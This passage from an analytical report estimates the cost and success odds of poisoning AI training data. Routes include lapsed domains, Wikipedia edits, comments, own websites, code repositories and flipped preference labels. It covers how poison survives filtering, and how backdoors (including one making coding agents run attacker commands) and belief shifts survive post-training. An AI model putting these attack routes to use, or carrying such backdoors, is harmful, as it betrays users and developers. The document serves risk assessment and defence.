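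Before buying anything, the attacker has to find out which domains have lapsed and what each one costs. If that takes 20 hours of skilled work (assumed), *F* is $2,000, and the total cost of the attack rises from $60 to $2,060. That is about $0.05 for each of the 40,000 images, more than 30 times the cost of the domains alone. An AI agent could probably do most of this work now, which might reduce the total to a few hundred dollars.

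Developers can now partly defend against this attack. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, come with a digital fingerprint of each image, and the most popular download tool has an option to reject images that don't match. This protects only developers who use the option. COYO-700M has a looser fingerprint, which an attacker can match with an altered image. Three datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no fingerprints when Carlini and colleagues revised it.

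The price of $0.0015 doesn't apply to the reference case. Common Crawl archives the pages themselves, so buying a domain after a crawl doesn't change the copy that developers train on. An attacker who buys a domain hoping to appear in future crawls is in the same position as any other website owner.

### Edits timed before a Wikipedia snapshot

The second attack that Carlini and colleagues studied needs almost no cash. The attacker tries to get edits into a periodic snapshot of Wikipedia before volunteers revert them. They estimated that this would work for 6.5% of English articles. For each article, they multiplied the chance that the edit is made before the article is copied by the chance that no volunteer reverts it in between, then averaged over all articles. The same analysis of 35 other languages gave figures from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 were easier to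 poison than English.

The team made no edits, so they inferred these figures from records of ordinary editing. Their assumptions about timing were cautious, but they left out account bans and limits on how fast one person can edit. They think poisoning on this scale is unlikely ever to happen.

If we assume an edit takes five minutes, it costs $1.67 of ordinary time. Only 6.5% of edits reach the snapshot, so the attacker needs about 15 edits for each one that survives, and each surviving edit costs about $26. Getting 250 edits into the snapshot would take about 3,800 attempts, 320 hours and $6,400, and moderators would very likely ban the accounts long before then. The $26 already accounts for the 6.5%, which is also part of the inclusion probability, so an assessor who divides $26 by the inclusion probability would count the 6.5% twice.

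This route can also poison only a small share of a dataset. English Wikipedia made up 1.5% of The Pile, so even an attacker who edited every article would have poisoned at most 0.1% of that dataset. That is plenty for a backdoor but may be too little to damage a model's general quality. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to the snapshots, so an assessor should treat the route as open until Wikimedia confirms that it is closed.

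### Websites, comments and code

The simplest way to place poisoned documents is to publish them on the attacker's own website, where nearly all of the cost is fixed. If a domain and hosting cost $75 a year and setup takes three hours at $20 an hour, the total is $135. That works out to about $0.14 per page for a site with 1,000 pages, or $13.50 per page for a site with ten. Putting many pages on one site lowers the cost of each, but a single blocklist entry can then exclude them all.

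The earlier toy example used a price of $0.01 per attempt. At $0.14, its 100,000 attempts would cost about $14,000 instead of $1,000. An attacker could lower the price to $0.01 again by putting more than 13,000 pages on each site, but may have trouble getting a crawler to visit most of a new site that large with no readers.

Public comments require no paid site, but each one takes time. Assuming two minutes each, a comment written and posted by hand costs $0.67. Posting the roughly 10,000 comments needed for an 11-point shift in belief would take about 350 hours and cost about $7,000 if every comment reached the training data. If only one in a hundred did, the cost would be about $700,000, which is beyond the means of any individual and most firms. Mass commenting is therefore affordable only with software, and the main expenses are then building the software and replacing the accounts that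 moderators close.

Even fewer prices are public for code. Hosting a public repository usually costs nothing, and an attack seems to need few poisoned samples. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a company blog post, describes a 2025 study in which about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000 were enough for a working backdoor. Assuming each sample takes 15 minutes of skilled work at $100 an hour, 20 samples cost $500. Getting model developers to include the repository in their training data is harder. An attacker could instead try to take over an established repository, but that means breaking into someone's account, which takes skill and carries criminal risk.

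None of these three routes has closed as the fingerprints closed part of the first one. Site owners can shut their comment sections and crawlers can skip unknown domains, but nobody is going to forbid publishing a web page or a code repository, because that is ordinary behaviour.

### Writing the text

Before language models, writing the text would have been one of the largest costs. A 250-document backdoor contains 420,000 tokens, or about 315,000 words. A person writing 500 words an hour would need 630 hours, which would cost $12,600 at $20 an hour. Generating the same amount with a language model would cost $0.42 to $4.20, assuming a price of $1 to $10 per million tokens, though prices vary widely and change often.

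Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used larger doses to plant a backdoor that made an AI agent run an attacker's commands on the user's computer. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the attack worked about 92% of the time on a model of 4 billion parameters, and it still worked sometimes at 0.0005%. If such a backdoor depends on the share of data poisoned, these percentages correspond to 10 billion and 50 million tokens in the reference case.

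The table shows the cost of generating text for several doses. The last column assumes that 1% of placements reach the training data and that each attempt needs its own text. The second assumption generally holds because curators remove duplicates.

| Goal | Poisoned tokens | Cost if everything gets in | Cost if 1% gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple backdoor, 250 documents | 420,000 | $0.42 to $4.20 | $42 to $420 |
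| Belief shift of about 11 points, if the number matters | 520,000 | $0.52 to $5.20 | $52 to $520 |
| More medical errors, 0.001% of a 100-billion-token run | 1 million | $1 to $10 | $100 to $1,000 |
| Agent backdoor, 0.0005% of the reference case | 50 million | $50 to $500 | $5,000 to $50,000 |
| Agent backdoor, 0.1% of the reference case | 10 billion | $10,000 to $100,000 | $1 million to $10 million |

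Generating a 1,000-token document costs $0.001 to $0.01. This is trivial for an attack that needs a few hundred or a few thousand documents, but a serious cost if the attacker has to poison a fixed share of a very large training set. The cost of writing can also matter when placement is extremely cheap. Controlling an image through a lapsed domain, for example, costs about as much as generating one such document.

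Having a person check each document for one minute adds $0.33 per document, at least 30 times the cost of generating the text. An attacker may skip the check, or have another model do it, and accept that some of the text will be useless.

### Routes into post-training data

Poisoning post-training takes far fewer examples than poisoning pretraining, but an outsider can't do it by publishing a page and waiting for a crawler. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, an account of the company's research on AI agents, describes another route, in which an attacker contributes poisoned examples to an open-source dataset that developers trust. Assuming two minutes of ordinary work per example, the 50 to 90 examples that planted a simple behaviour in GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost $33 to $60. Persuading developers to use the dataset could take months, and there is no good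 basis for pricing that.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study published in November, warns that poisoned datasets or checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model, which other developers may download and build on. Someone who publishes a poisoned checkpoint doesn't have to place any documents, so the estimate leaves out the dose and the inclusion probability and includes only the cost of preparing the model and getting others to adopt it.

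Preparing a backdoored model may be cheap. In *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Pogorelec (2026) reports on a technique that plants a backdoor through small changes to the model, without retraining. This is model tampering rather than data poisoning, but the same attacker could spend money on either.

Attackers can also pay for computing to test their examples before using them. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of its small benchmarks took about 76 hours on a single GPU, the type of chip developers use to train models. Each run, which included fine-tuning and testing a model, took about three minutes, so this is enough time for roughly 1,500 runs. The paper puts the cloud bill at $75 to $150, which implies $1 to $2 per GPU-hour.

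Testing is a fixed cost, and it is high per example because the small benchmarks used only two to five poisoned examples each. It works out at $15 to $75 per example. The team's larger runs took 40 minutes each, and 1,500 of them would cost $1,000 to $2,000 at the same rates. An attacker would also need a model and clean data similar to the developer's for the tests to be informative. Muhamed and colleagues expect the equivalent runs for pretraining to cost orders of magnitude more, so such testing is mainly an option for attacks on fine-tuning.

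Attackers can also poison the human labels used in training. Developers pay people to compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, then train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. A dishonest worker can mark the worse one instead. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) measured such an attack in reversed labels instead of dollars. They started from an existing attack that reversed 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer, and calculated how many of those reversals were unnecessary.

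The reduction in reversed labels depended on the size of the dataset. With 160,800 comparisons it was 20% to 30%, depending on the model, so the attack needed about 5,600 to 6,400 reversed labels instead of 8,040. With 73,907 comparisons it was 8% to 13%, and with 3,820 there was none. Kusaka and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. When a dataset has many more comparisons than the model has features for judging an answer, different sets of reversed labels have the same effect on the model, and an attacker can choose the smallest set.

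Using 30% fewer labels made the attack cheaper but weakened it on the largest dataset. The smallest of the three models gave answers 55% longer than normal after the original attack but only 27% longer after the cheaper one, a loss of about half the effect. The two larger models kept about 80% of the effect. On the middle dataset, the cheaper attack preserved much more of the effect, and in one model the effect grew.

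If we assume that each comparison takes one minute, 8,040 labels take 134 hours. The reduced attack takes 93 to 107 hours, or about $1,900 to $2,100 of the worker's time. The employer pays for that time, so a worker who would have taken the job anyway bears almost no cost and may even profit. However, Kusaka and colleagues assume an attacker who can see the whole dataset and reverse any label, whereas a real worker sees only the comparisons that the employer assigns. Controlling thousands of particular labels would probably take a group of workers or a corrupt supplier.

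### Costs missing from the published prices

The published figures cover domains, computing and counts of labels, but leave out most of what an attacker would spend. Skilled time is the clearest omission, since 20 hours of it costs over 30 times as much as the $60 of domains. Accounts cost less individually but can add up. Assuming an account takes three minutes to create and a moderator closes it after ten comments, accounts add $0.10 to the cost of each comment. Identity checks on new members could raise that a great deal.

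Failed attempts raise the price per item too, and an attacker who doesn't know which placements failed can't save money by repeating only those.

Legal risk is the hardest cost to estimate. A firm that publishes false claims about a competitor can be sued, and a worker who sabotages labels breaks a contract and perhaps the law. Assuming a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss, the expected cost is $1,000, more than the cash price of most attacks described here. That risk matters to a firm with assets and a reputation, but it may not matter at all to an anonymous individual in a country where nobody is likely to investigate.

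The prices in the table are for placing one item, before dividing by the inclusion probability. Generating the text adds an assumed $0.001 to $0.01 per 1,000 tokens.

| Route | Fixed cost | Price per placed item | Main costs left out of the price per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed domains, for image datasets | $2,000 of skilled time (assumed) | $0.0015 in bulk, up to $1 for chosen captions (inferred) | Skilled time, yearly renewal |
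| Wikipedia edits before a snapshot | $1,000 of skilled time (assumed) | $1.67 per edit (assumed), or $26 per edit that reaches the snapshot (inferred) | Banned accounts |
| Attacker's own websites | $135 per site (assumed) | $0.14 with 1,000 pages per site, $13.50 with ten; includes the fixed cost (inferred) | Failed attempts, especially from blocklists |
| Public comments, by hand | None | $0.67 (assumed) | Account creation, removal by moderators |
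| Code repositories | None | $25 per sample (assumed) | Getting developers to use the code, criminal liability if the attacker takes over a repository |
| Open datasets for fine-tuning | $75 to $150 for optional testing (reported estimate) | $0.67 per example (assumed) | Months of building trust, skilled time |
| Human preference labels | Cost of getting hired (unknown) | $0.33 of working time, before wages (assumed) | Recruiting other workers, breach of contract |

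## How many poisoned documents survive collection and filtering

Most poisoned documents placed online never reach a model, but researchers had hardly measured the inclusion probability *p* for ordinary websites before this year. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues warned that rule-based filters would miss some poison, but they left testing to future work. Later experiments mostly skipped the question. Souly and colleagues added their gibberish documents directly to the training data, and Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, added the agent backdoor to an already filtered dataset.

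Graf and colleagues partly filled this gap in July 2026 with HALFLIFE, a method that estimates each of the three probabilities that make up *p*. For comments on public web pages, they estimated *p* at about 0.13%, or one attempt in 770.

### From a comment section to the training data

Graf and colleagues took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive and found comment sections on about 6,200 (3.4%) of them. To avoid harming anyone, they replaced existing comments in the archived copies with planted ones rather than posting on real websites. They then ran the altered pages through the extraction and filtering software behind Olmo 3.

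Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Rules about length, repetition and blocklisted sites then passed 28.8% of the pages, an English-language check passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left. Multiplied together, the three filters passed 5.5%, so

*p* = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The filters didn't single out the planted comments much, since only 7.2% of pages with their original comments passed. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but survival did not significantly improve. Whether a comment survives probably depends mostly on the page around it.

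Sampling error is a smaller problem than what the estimate leaves out. If the team altered every comment page in the sample, about 240 survived, which gives a margin of error of roughly 13% either way. But a page with a comment section may not accept comments from strangers. In a separate sample, only 84,429 of 372,883 comment pages (23%) let people post without an account, so *p* falls to about 0.03% for an attacker with no accounts. Spam filters and moderators would reduce *p* further, but a simulation on archived pages can't measure by how much.

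The calculation also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already captured. A real attacker needs the crawler to return after they post a comment and before the developer stops collecting data, which HALFLIFE does not account for. If we assume the crawler returns in time to half of the pages, the attacker needs twice as many attempts.

The number of poisoned documents that survive could be quite different with another developer's software. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) compares three programs for extracting text from web pages, each followed by the same filters. Of the pages that survived, 61% survived with only one of the three programs. A poisoned page in one company's training data may therefore be missing from a competitor's, even if both started from the same crawl.

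### What the attacker would have to post

If 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker needs about 192,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

That figure assumes an attacker who picks pages blindly, and most of the failures come from pages with no comment section. If the attacker posts only where a site accepts comments, only the last two factors apply, so *p* is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, and about 6,300 posts are enough. If the attacker also keeps to English pages, *p* might reach 10% and the number of posts might fall to 2,600, assuming that English pages pass the remaining filters about as often as other pages.

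The threshold of 250 documents was measured with documents over 30 times as long as the planted comments, which averaged about 50 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 texts that short can plant a backdoor. A comment might work nearly as well as a long document if the effect depends on the number of training steps that include poison, but if it depends on the number of tokens, the attacker needs 8,400 comments in the training data instead of 250.

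The table shows the number of posts for several doses. All the figures are inferred, and the last column uses the earlier assumption that a comment posted by hand costs $0.67.

| Dose in the training data | Comments that must get in | Blind attempts (0.13%) | Posts where sites accept comments (4%) | Cost of those posts by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple backdoor, if documents count | 250 | 192,000 | 6,300 | $4,200 |
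| Simple backdoor, if tokens count (420,000) | 8,400 | 6.5 million | 212,000 | $140,000 |
| Belief shift of about 11 points (520,000 tokens) | 10,400 | 8 million | 263,000 | $175,000 |
| The same shift, if the share counts (100 million tokens) | 2 million | 1.5 billion | 51 million | $34 million |

A professional working alone could afford the $4,200, and a firm could afford the $175,000. Software would lower both costs, but how much depends on how quickly moderators close the accounts.

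An attacker who needed 51 million posts would struggle to find enough pages for them. If 3.4% of the 2.14 billion pages in the August 2026 crawl have comment sections, there are about 73 million such pages, and the attacker would have to comment on 70% of them. Perhaps 16 million take posts without an account. If belief manipulation does depend on the poisoned share of the training data, comments alone are not a realistic way to do it in the reference case.

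Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's data, which is only 0.067%. The comparison shows how much of the web strangers can affect, but an attacker would have to try every page in the archive to affect 0.13% of the pages.

### Advertisements and rewritten pages

Anyone can buy advertisements in bulk to place text on other people's websites, but that text probably won't reach Common Crawl's archive. Graf and colleagues checked 1,056,481 advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty, because advertising networks fill them only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl doesn't run it.

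The team then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most of the slots filled, but 76% of them held the advertisement in a separate frame that text extraction doesn't reach. About 6% contained readable text, none of it written by an advertiser. With no successes in a million slots, *p* is probably below 0.0003%, and 250 inclusions would take at least 88 million placements. *p* may well be zero, because the obstacle is how the networks deliver advertisements. The study left out sponsored articles, which publishers put on the page themselves.

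After filtering, some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects four types of poison, using 257 to 310 documents of each type that had already passed the filters. Claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3% of the rewritten documents. Gibberish following a trigger survived in 1.2%, and text meant to make a model repeat its instructions in 1.0%. Harmful answers survived in 70%, but the triggers that came with them survived in only 6.7%, so the two would seldom appear together in the training data.

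If a developer trains only on rewritten text, a blind comment about a brand has about a 0.085% chance of inclusion instead of 0.13%. Gibberish has at most about a 0.0016% chance, so 250 inclusions would take at least about 16 million attempts. A developer who also trains on the original pages loses this protection.

The result makes it risky to combine the best-known estimate of how many poisoned documents an attack needs with the best-known survival rate. Souly and colleagues measured the first, 250 documents, using gibberish, while Graf and colleagues measured the second, 0.13%, using fluent questions and answers. Gibberish may survive less often, even with ordinary filters.

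### Poison already in the archives

Some website owners already serve bad data to AI crawlers on purpose, which lets researchers check the simulations against real cases. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a November study from the German security research centre CISPA, traced the output of several tools that do this. (A different Zhang and colleagues ran the 2024 pretraining experiments.) One tool, Poison Fountain, supplies text and code with deliberate errors. Others, known as tarpits, lead crawlers through endless generated pages to waste their time.

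The CISPA team found eight public addresses serving this kind of material and searched for them in Common Crawl's archives from January to June 2026. The archives contained 564 distinct documents from three of the addresses: 495 from a tarpit called Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit, and only 14 from Poison Fountain. The other five had no output in the archives for reasons such as blocking AI crawlers or returning only error messages.

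The count is a minimum, because it covers only addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, and AI companies don't publish what their own crawlers collect. Still, at 14 documents in six months, it would take about nine years for 250 documents from a single address to enter Common Crawl, even if filtering removed none of them.

Zhang and colleagues also searched FineWeb, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl. In the parts that came from two 2025 crawls, they found one of the 36 Nepenthes pages that Common Crawl had captured in those crawls. That is 2.8%, close to the 3.0% they had predicted by running archived pages through a copy of FineWeb's filters. One page is too few to confirm the rate, but it shows that output from a deployed tool can pass every stage of collection and filtering and enter a real training dataset.

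Code got through far more easily. The team ran about 1,000 Poison Fountain code samples through the filters used for StarCoder2, an open coding model. The filters kept 93.6% of them, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. Three annotators checked 164 of the samples by hand and found errors in 66.5%. Among the checked samples that passed the filters, 65.2% had errors, so filtering made almost no difference to the error rate. These figures apply only to code that someone has already put in a public repository and that the developer has collected.

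Whether ordinary text survived depended much more on which filters the developer chose. The table shows the share that passed each of three public curation pipelines. C4 and DCLM, like FineWeb, are public training datasets made from Common Crawl.

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Tarpit pages generated for the study | 0% to 6.7% | 3.6% to 3.8% | 0% to 2.0% |
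| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text survived filtering at a higher rate than the average web page in two of the pipelines, partly because it is all in English and most of the crawl isn't. Most of it reads like technical documentation, and FineWeb's filters removed an even larger share of real documentation, so they evidently removed the text because of its form and not its errors. In another test, a tarpit's survival rate in FineWeb's filters ranged from 0% to 92% when only the page format was changed.

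Filters that check for correctness would be hard to build. The CISPA team asked six language models to find the errors. The best model's agreement with the human annotators was 0.57, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 among the annotators themselves.

None of this shows that the tools have damaged a model, and the team didn't train one to test this. Each error the annotators confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 responses collected from Poison Fountain. A backdoor needs many documents that teach the same thing, so 250 documents with 250 different mistakes wouldn't create one.

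The measurements also give a rough value of *p* for an attacker's own website. Among unfiltered English pages, 33% passed FineWeb's filters, 47% passed C4's and about 1% passed DCLM's, though the DCLM figure is based on about four pages. If poisoned pages pass at the same rates as ordinary ones, an attacker would need 530 to 30,000 crawled pages to get 250 included. At $135 per 1,000-page site, that would cost $135 to about $4,000. This range doesn't account for the chance that a crawler never visits a new site, which may be the larger obstacle.

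### Does filtering only raise the price?

*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026), a paper mostly about the cost of removing backdoors from models, argues in an appendix that low survival rates offer little protection because the attacker can place more documents. If a filter removes a fraction *f* of poisoned documents, the attacker needs 1/(1 − *f*) times as many. Removing 90% raises the requirement from 250 documents to 2,500, and removing 99% raises it to 25,000. Xu and colleagues regard neither number as a barrier at the scale of the web. They suggest judging a filter by how much it adds to the attacker's costs, and they found no paper on defences that reports this.

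The arithmetic is right, but whether the extra documents are affordable depends on how the attacker plants them. Xu and colleagues treat the cost of one more document as negligible. That is roughly true for pages on an attacker's own sites, which cost $0.14 each, or $3,500 for 25,000. Posting 25,000 comments by hand costs about $17,000, more than most individuals would spend.

The argument also needs the filter to treat each document more or less independently, an assumption that Xu and colleagues state openly. Suppose it holds. The number of documents that get in then varies around its average by roughly the square root of that average. To be 95% sure of at least 250, the attacker needs an average of 277, because

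277 − 1.645 × √277 ≈ 250

For comments on pages that accept them, this means about 7,000 posts instead of 6,300. Insurance against bad luck costs only 11% more.

### When documents fail together

If all the poisoned documents share a pattern that a curator can detect, a single filtering rule can remove every one of them. If the probability that a curator applies such a rule is *q*, the attack's chance of success is at most 1 − *q*, however many documents the attacker places. Placing more documents might even lower that chance, since a pattern that appears 25,000 times is easier to notice than one that appears 250 times.

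A single rule or setting can have an effect this large. One formatting rule accounted for 97.2% of the Poison Fountain text that the CISPA team's filters removed. The documentation for Resiliparse, the program that extracted the text in HALFLIFE, lists a single option for treating comment sections as main content. A developer who excluded comments during extraction could reduce the 4% to nearly zero for every commenter at once. WordPress runs on 85% of the comment pages that Graf and colleagues identified, so a change in its default settings could also close many of them.

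Most attacks will fall somewhere between documents surviving independently and all surviving or being removed together. The next table illustrates this with an attacker whose expected number of inclusions is always 277. The documents are split into equal groups, such as websites, and each group has a 50% chance of being removed entirely by a rule. The 50% is an assumption, and the results depend on it.

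| How the documents' fates are linked | Chance of at least 250 inclusions |
|---|---|
| One group | 50% |
| 10 groups | 62% |
| 100 groups | 80% |
| Every document independent | 95% |

Doubling the number of documents raises the chance to about 95% with ten groups, but leaves it at 50% with one. An assessor therefore needs to know how many separate decisions determine whether the attacker reaches the dose, as well as how many documents the attacker can afford. Using more groups also costs more, and at $135 per site, a hundred websites cost $13,500.

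A backdoor's poisoned documents must share a pattern, because they all have to teach the model the same response to the same trigger. This seems to help the defender only if the curator can find the pattern without knowing the trigger, and 250 documents are very few among the 10 billion in the reference case. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for training data that combines images and text. The filter looks for suspicious relationships between examples and adjusts how much it removes, but it can still miss small sets of poisoned examples. When more than 5% of the data was poisoned, removing a fixed 5% instead left one attack working 97.6% of the time.

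Poisoned documents may be easier to detect by their origin than by their content. The CISPA team looked for recurring strings that would identify Poison Fountain's output but found none that worked, because the service generates a new response to every request. However, the team could trace the responses through Common Crawl's records, and all of them came from one address, so a single blocklist entry would have removed all 14 documents.

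### Inclusion probabilities for the estimate

The values below apply to single documents and assume that each is kept or removed independently of the others. An assessor can account for the risk that one rule removes every poisoned document by multiplying *s*, the probability of success, by 1 − *q*, where *q* is the probability of such a removal.

| Route | Inclusion probability, *p* | Left out of the figure |
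|---|---|---|
| Public comments, pages chosen blindly | 0.13% (measured in simulation) | Closed comment forms, moderation, whether the crawler returns |
| Public comments, only where sites accept them | 4% (inferred) | Moderation, whether the crawler returns |
| Attacker's own pages in English | 1% to 47% once crawled (inferred from ordinary pages) | Whether a crawler visits, removal of repeated pages across crawls |
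| Code in public repositories | 94% once collected (measured) | Whether the developer collects the repository |
| Online advertisements | Close to zero (measured) | Sponsored articles |

The earlier toy example used a survival rate of 1% and broke even at about 0.22%. Blind commenting falls below that break-even rate, while commenting only where sites accept comments exceeds it. With the example's other values (a dose of 1,000 documents, $0.01 per attempt, a fixed cost of $500 and an expected return of $5,000), a blind attacker makes 770,000 attempts and loses about $3,200. An attacker who posts only where sites accept comments makes 25,000 attempts, spends $750 including the fixed cost, and expects to gain $4,250. If there is also a 50% chance that one rule removes everything, the expected return halves to $2,500 and the expected gain falls to $1,750. Placing more comments would reduce that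 gain further, because it adds cost without making the rule less likely to remove them all.

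## Whether the effect survives later training and reaches users

An attack can still fail after the dose gets into the training data. The developer goes on training the model on clean text and then turns it into an assistant, and both steps can weaken the poison's effect. A backdoor also does nothing until somebody supplies its trigger, and a shifted belief matters only if users ask about the subject. The probability of success *s*, which the toy example set at 10%, has to account for all these ways to fail.

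### Clean text after the poison

Souly and colleagues tested whether further clean training would remove the backdoor from the Pythia model that switched from English to German. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they trained the model on clean text only for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell slowly. In a run with the poison near the end of pretraining, it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered it by about the same amount. How fast it fell also depended on how they had mixed the poison into earlier batches, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

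Further training on clean text helped the attacker in one respect, by making the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German for phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped this, so a tester was less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

*Hubble* (2025), a set of open models for studying memorisation, seems to point to faster forgetting. Its developers inserted passages such as book extracts and biographies into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Models trained on 500 billion tokens remembered a passage less well than those trained on 100 billion, and they could forget it if it didn't appear again. The 72-model experiment found little such dilution. Both results can be right, because recalling one passage is a different task from learning from hundreds of documents that a phrase leads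 to gibberish. An attacker who wants a model to recall a specific false statement from a handful of pages should probably expect results like *Hubble*'s.

The 72-model experiment allows for most of this forgetting because it measured each model at the end of pretraining, after any clean text that followed the last poisoned document. It doesn't cover midtraining, the shorter run on selected data that often comes next. Hu and colleagues, who planted the agent backdoor, say midtraining's effect on poison is unknown. Midtraining could even strengthen the poison if the selected data includes a poisoned page. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about the behaviour of AI systems to the training of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Adding them only in midtraining, the last 10% of the run, produced most of the effect.

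### Backdoors after post-training

Zhang and colleagues (2024) put their poisoned models through fairly light post-training, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the gibberish backdoor survived almost intact, and some models answered every triggered prompt with gibberish. The backdoor for repeating confidential instructions also survived, and in models with more than 1 billion parameters it extracted more than a hand-written attack did from clean models. The backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests did not survive. The trigger changed answers and often made them incoherent, but a safety classifier found no consistent rise in unsafe answers.

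Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had reported the opposite in *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known earlier work on the question. As Souly and colleagues describe it, Hubinger's team fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to insert security flaws into code, or to print a hostile phrase, when a trigger appeared. The backdoors persisted through standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. But the team planted them after pretraining, with large amounts of malicious fine-tuning data, so the results show that well-established backdoors can persist but are weak evidence about backdoors planted through a few hundred web documents.

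Souly and colleagues simulated safety training by training their poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, which cut the backdoor's success rate nearly to zero. For a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%. These examples directly contradict the planted behaviour, much as a developer's safety data contradicts harmful answers.

The test of the agent backdoor is the newest and most complete. After pretraining on 100 billion tokens, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 144,000 clean examples, trained them on 9,369 pairs of answers, and finished with reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. They counted a prompt as a success if the model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries. The table gives the success rates after all of this training, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned.

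| Model size (parameters) | Trigger is ordinary text in the victim's own request | Trigger is a rare string the attacker must supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Fine-tuning made this backdoor stronger. In the largest model, the rate for the ordinary trigger rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after fine-tuning, apparently because the model first had to learn the chat format in which the command was useful. The two later training stages had little further effect.

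A single try with the rare string worked 1.8% of the time in the largest model. If tries were independent, 32 of them would produce at least one success on 44% of prompts, but the team observed 10.5%. Repeating the attack helps less than expected because the backdoor evidently works on a few prompts and almost never on the rest.

All these rates came from runs with 100 million poisoned tokens. With 250 documents, enough to plant a simple backdoor, the command appeared in none of five runs. With 2,500, one model with 4 billion parameters produced it for 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000, single runs of different sizes produced it for between 0.6% and 20.8% of prompts. The documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them held much less text than the 250 that produced gibberish, and the smallest doses may have failed to create a backdoor at all, rather than creating one that post-training removed.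 Even so, the earlier working range for complex behaviours, 250 to several thousand documents, looks too low for this one. A better starting estimate for an assessor is 50,000 short documents, or about 10 million tokens, though even that may not be enough.

For larger models, the evidence comes from a different attack. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor directly in finished models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, then trained them further as an unsuspecting developer would. Clean fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. Reinforcement learning left it at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, which is enough to show that the success rate fell during fine-tuning, though the differences between models may be noise.

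### Beliefs after post-training

Belief manipulation has been less durable. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their models on clean safety and chat examples, then repeated the brand comparisons. The table shows how many percentage points of the shift remained for each share of poisoned pretraining data.

| Model size (parameters) | Left at 0.001% | Left at 0.01% | Left at 0.1% | Part of the original shift kept at 0.1% |
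|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 14% |

In the largest model, an effect of two or three points remained at every dose, so using a hundred times as much poison did not increase the lasting effect. Each score is based on about 60 test comparisons, so a shift that small could be chance, although all fifteen shifts are positive. Poison in the form closest to ordinary web prose left no effect in this model (−0.3 points).

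Zhang and colleagues had found that a bias towards the attacker's choice did outlast post-training, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their dose was 100 million tokens, about twice Graf and colleagues' largest. The two teams also used different post-training data, so it isn't clear which result would hold for a bigger model.

Tice and colleagues studied a broader disposition and used far more text, about 5.5 billion tokens. They asked their models to choose between a responsible action and a deceptive or power-seeking one. Before post-training, an ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time. Training on documents about AI systems behaving well cut this to 9%. After post-training, the rate was still 9%, compared with 34% for the ordinary model under the same instructions. Documents about AI systems behaving badly raised the initial rate to 51%, but after post-training the model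 trained on them behaved better than the ordinary one. An attacker therefore can't assume that the effect of harmful documents will last just because the effect of beneficial ones did.

### Why the results disagree

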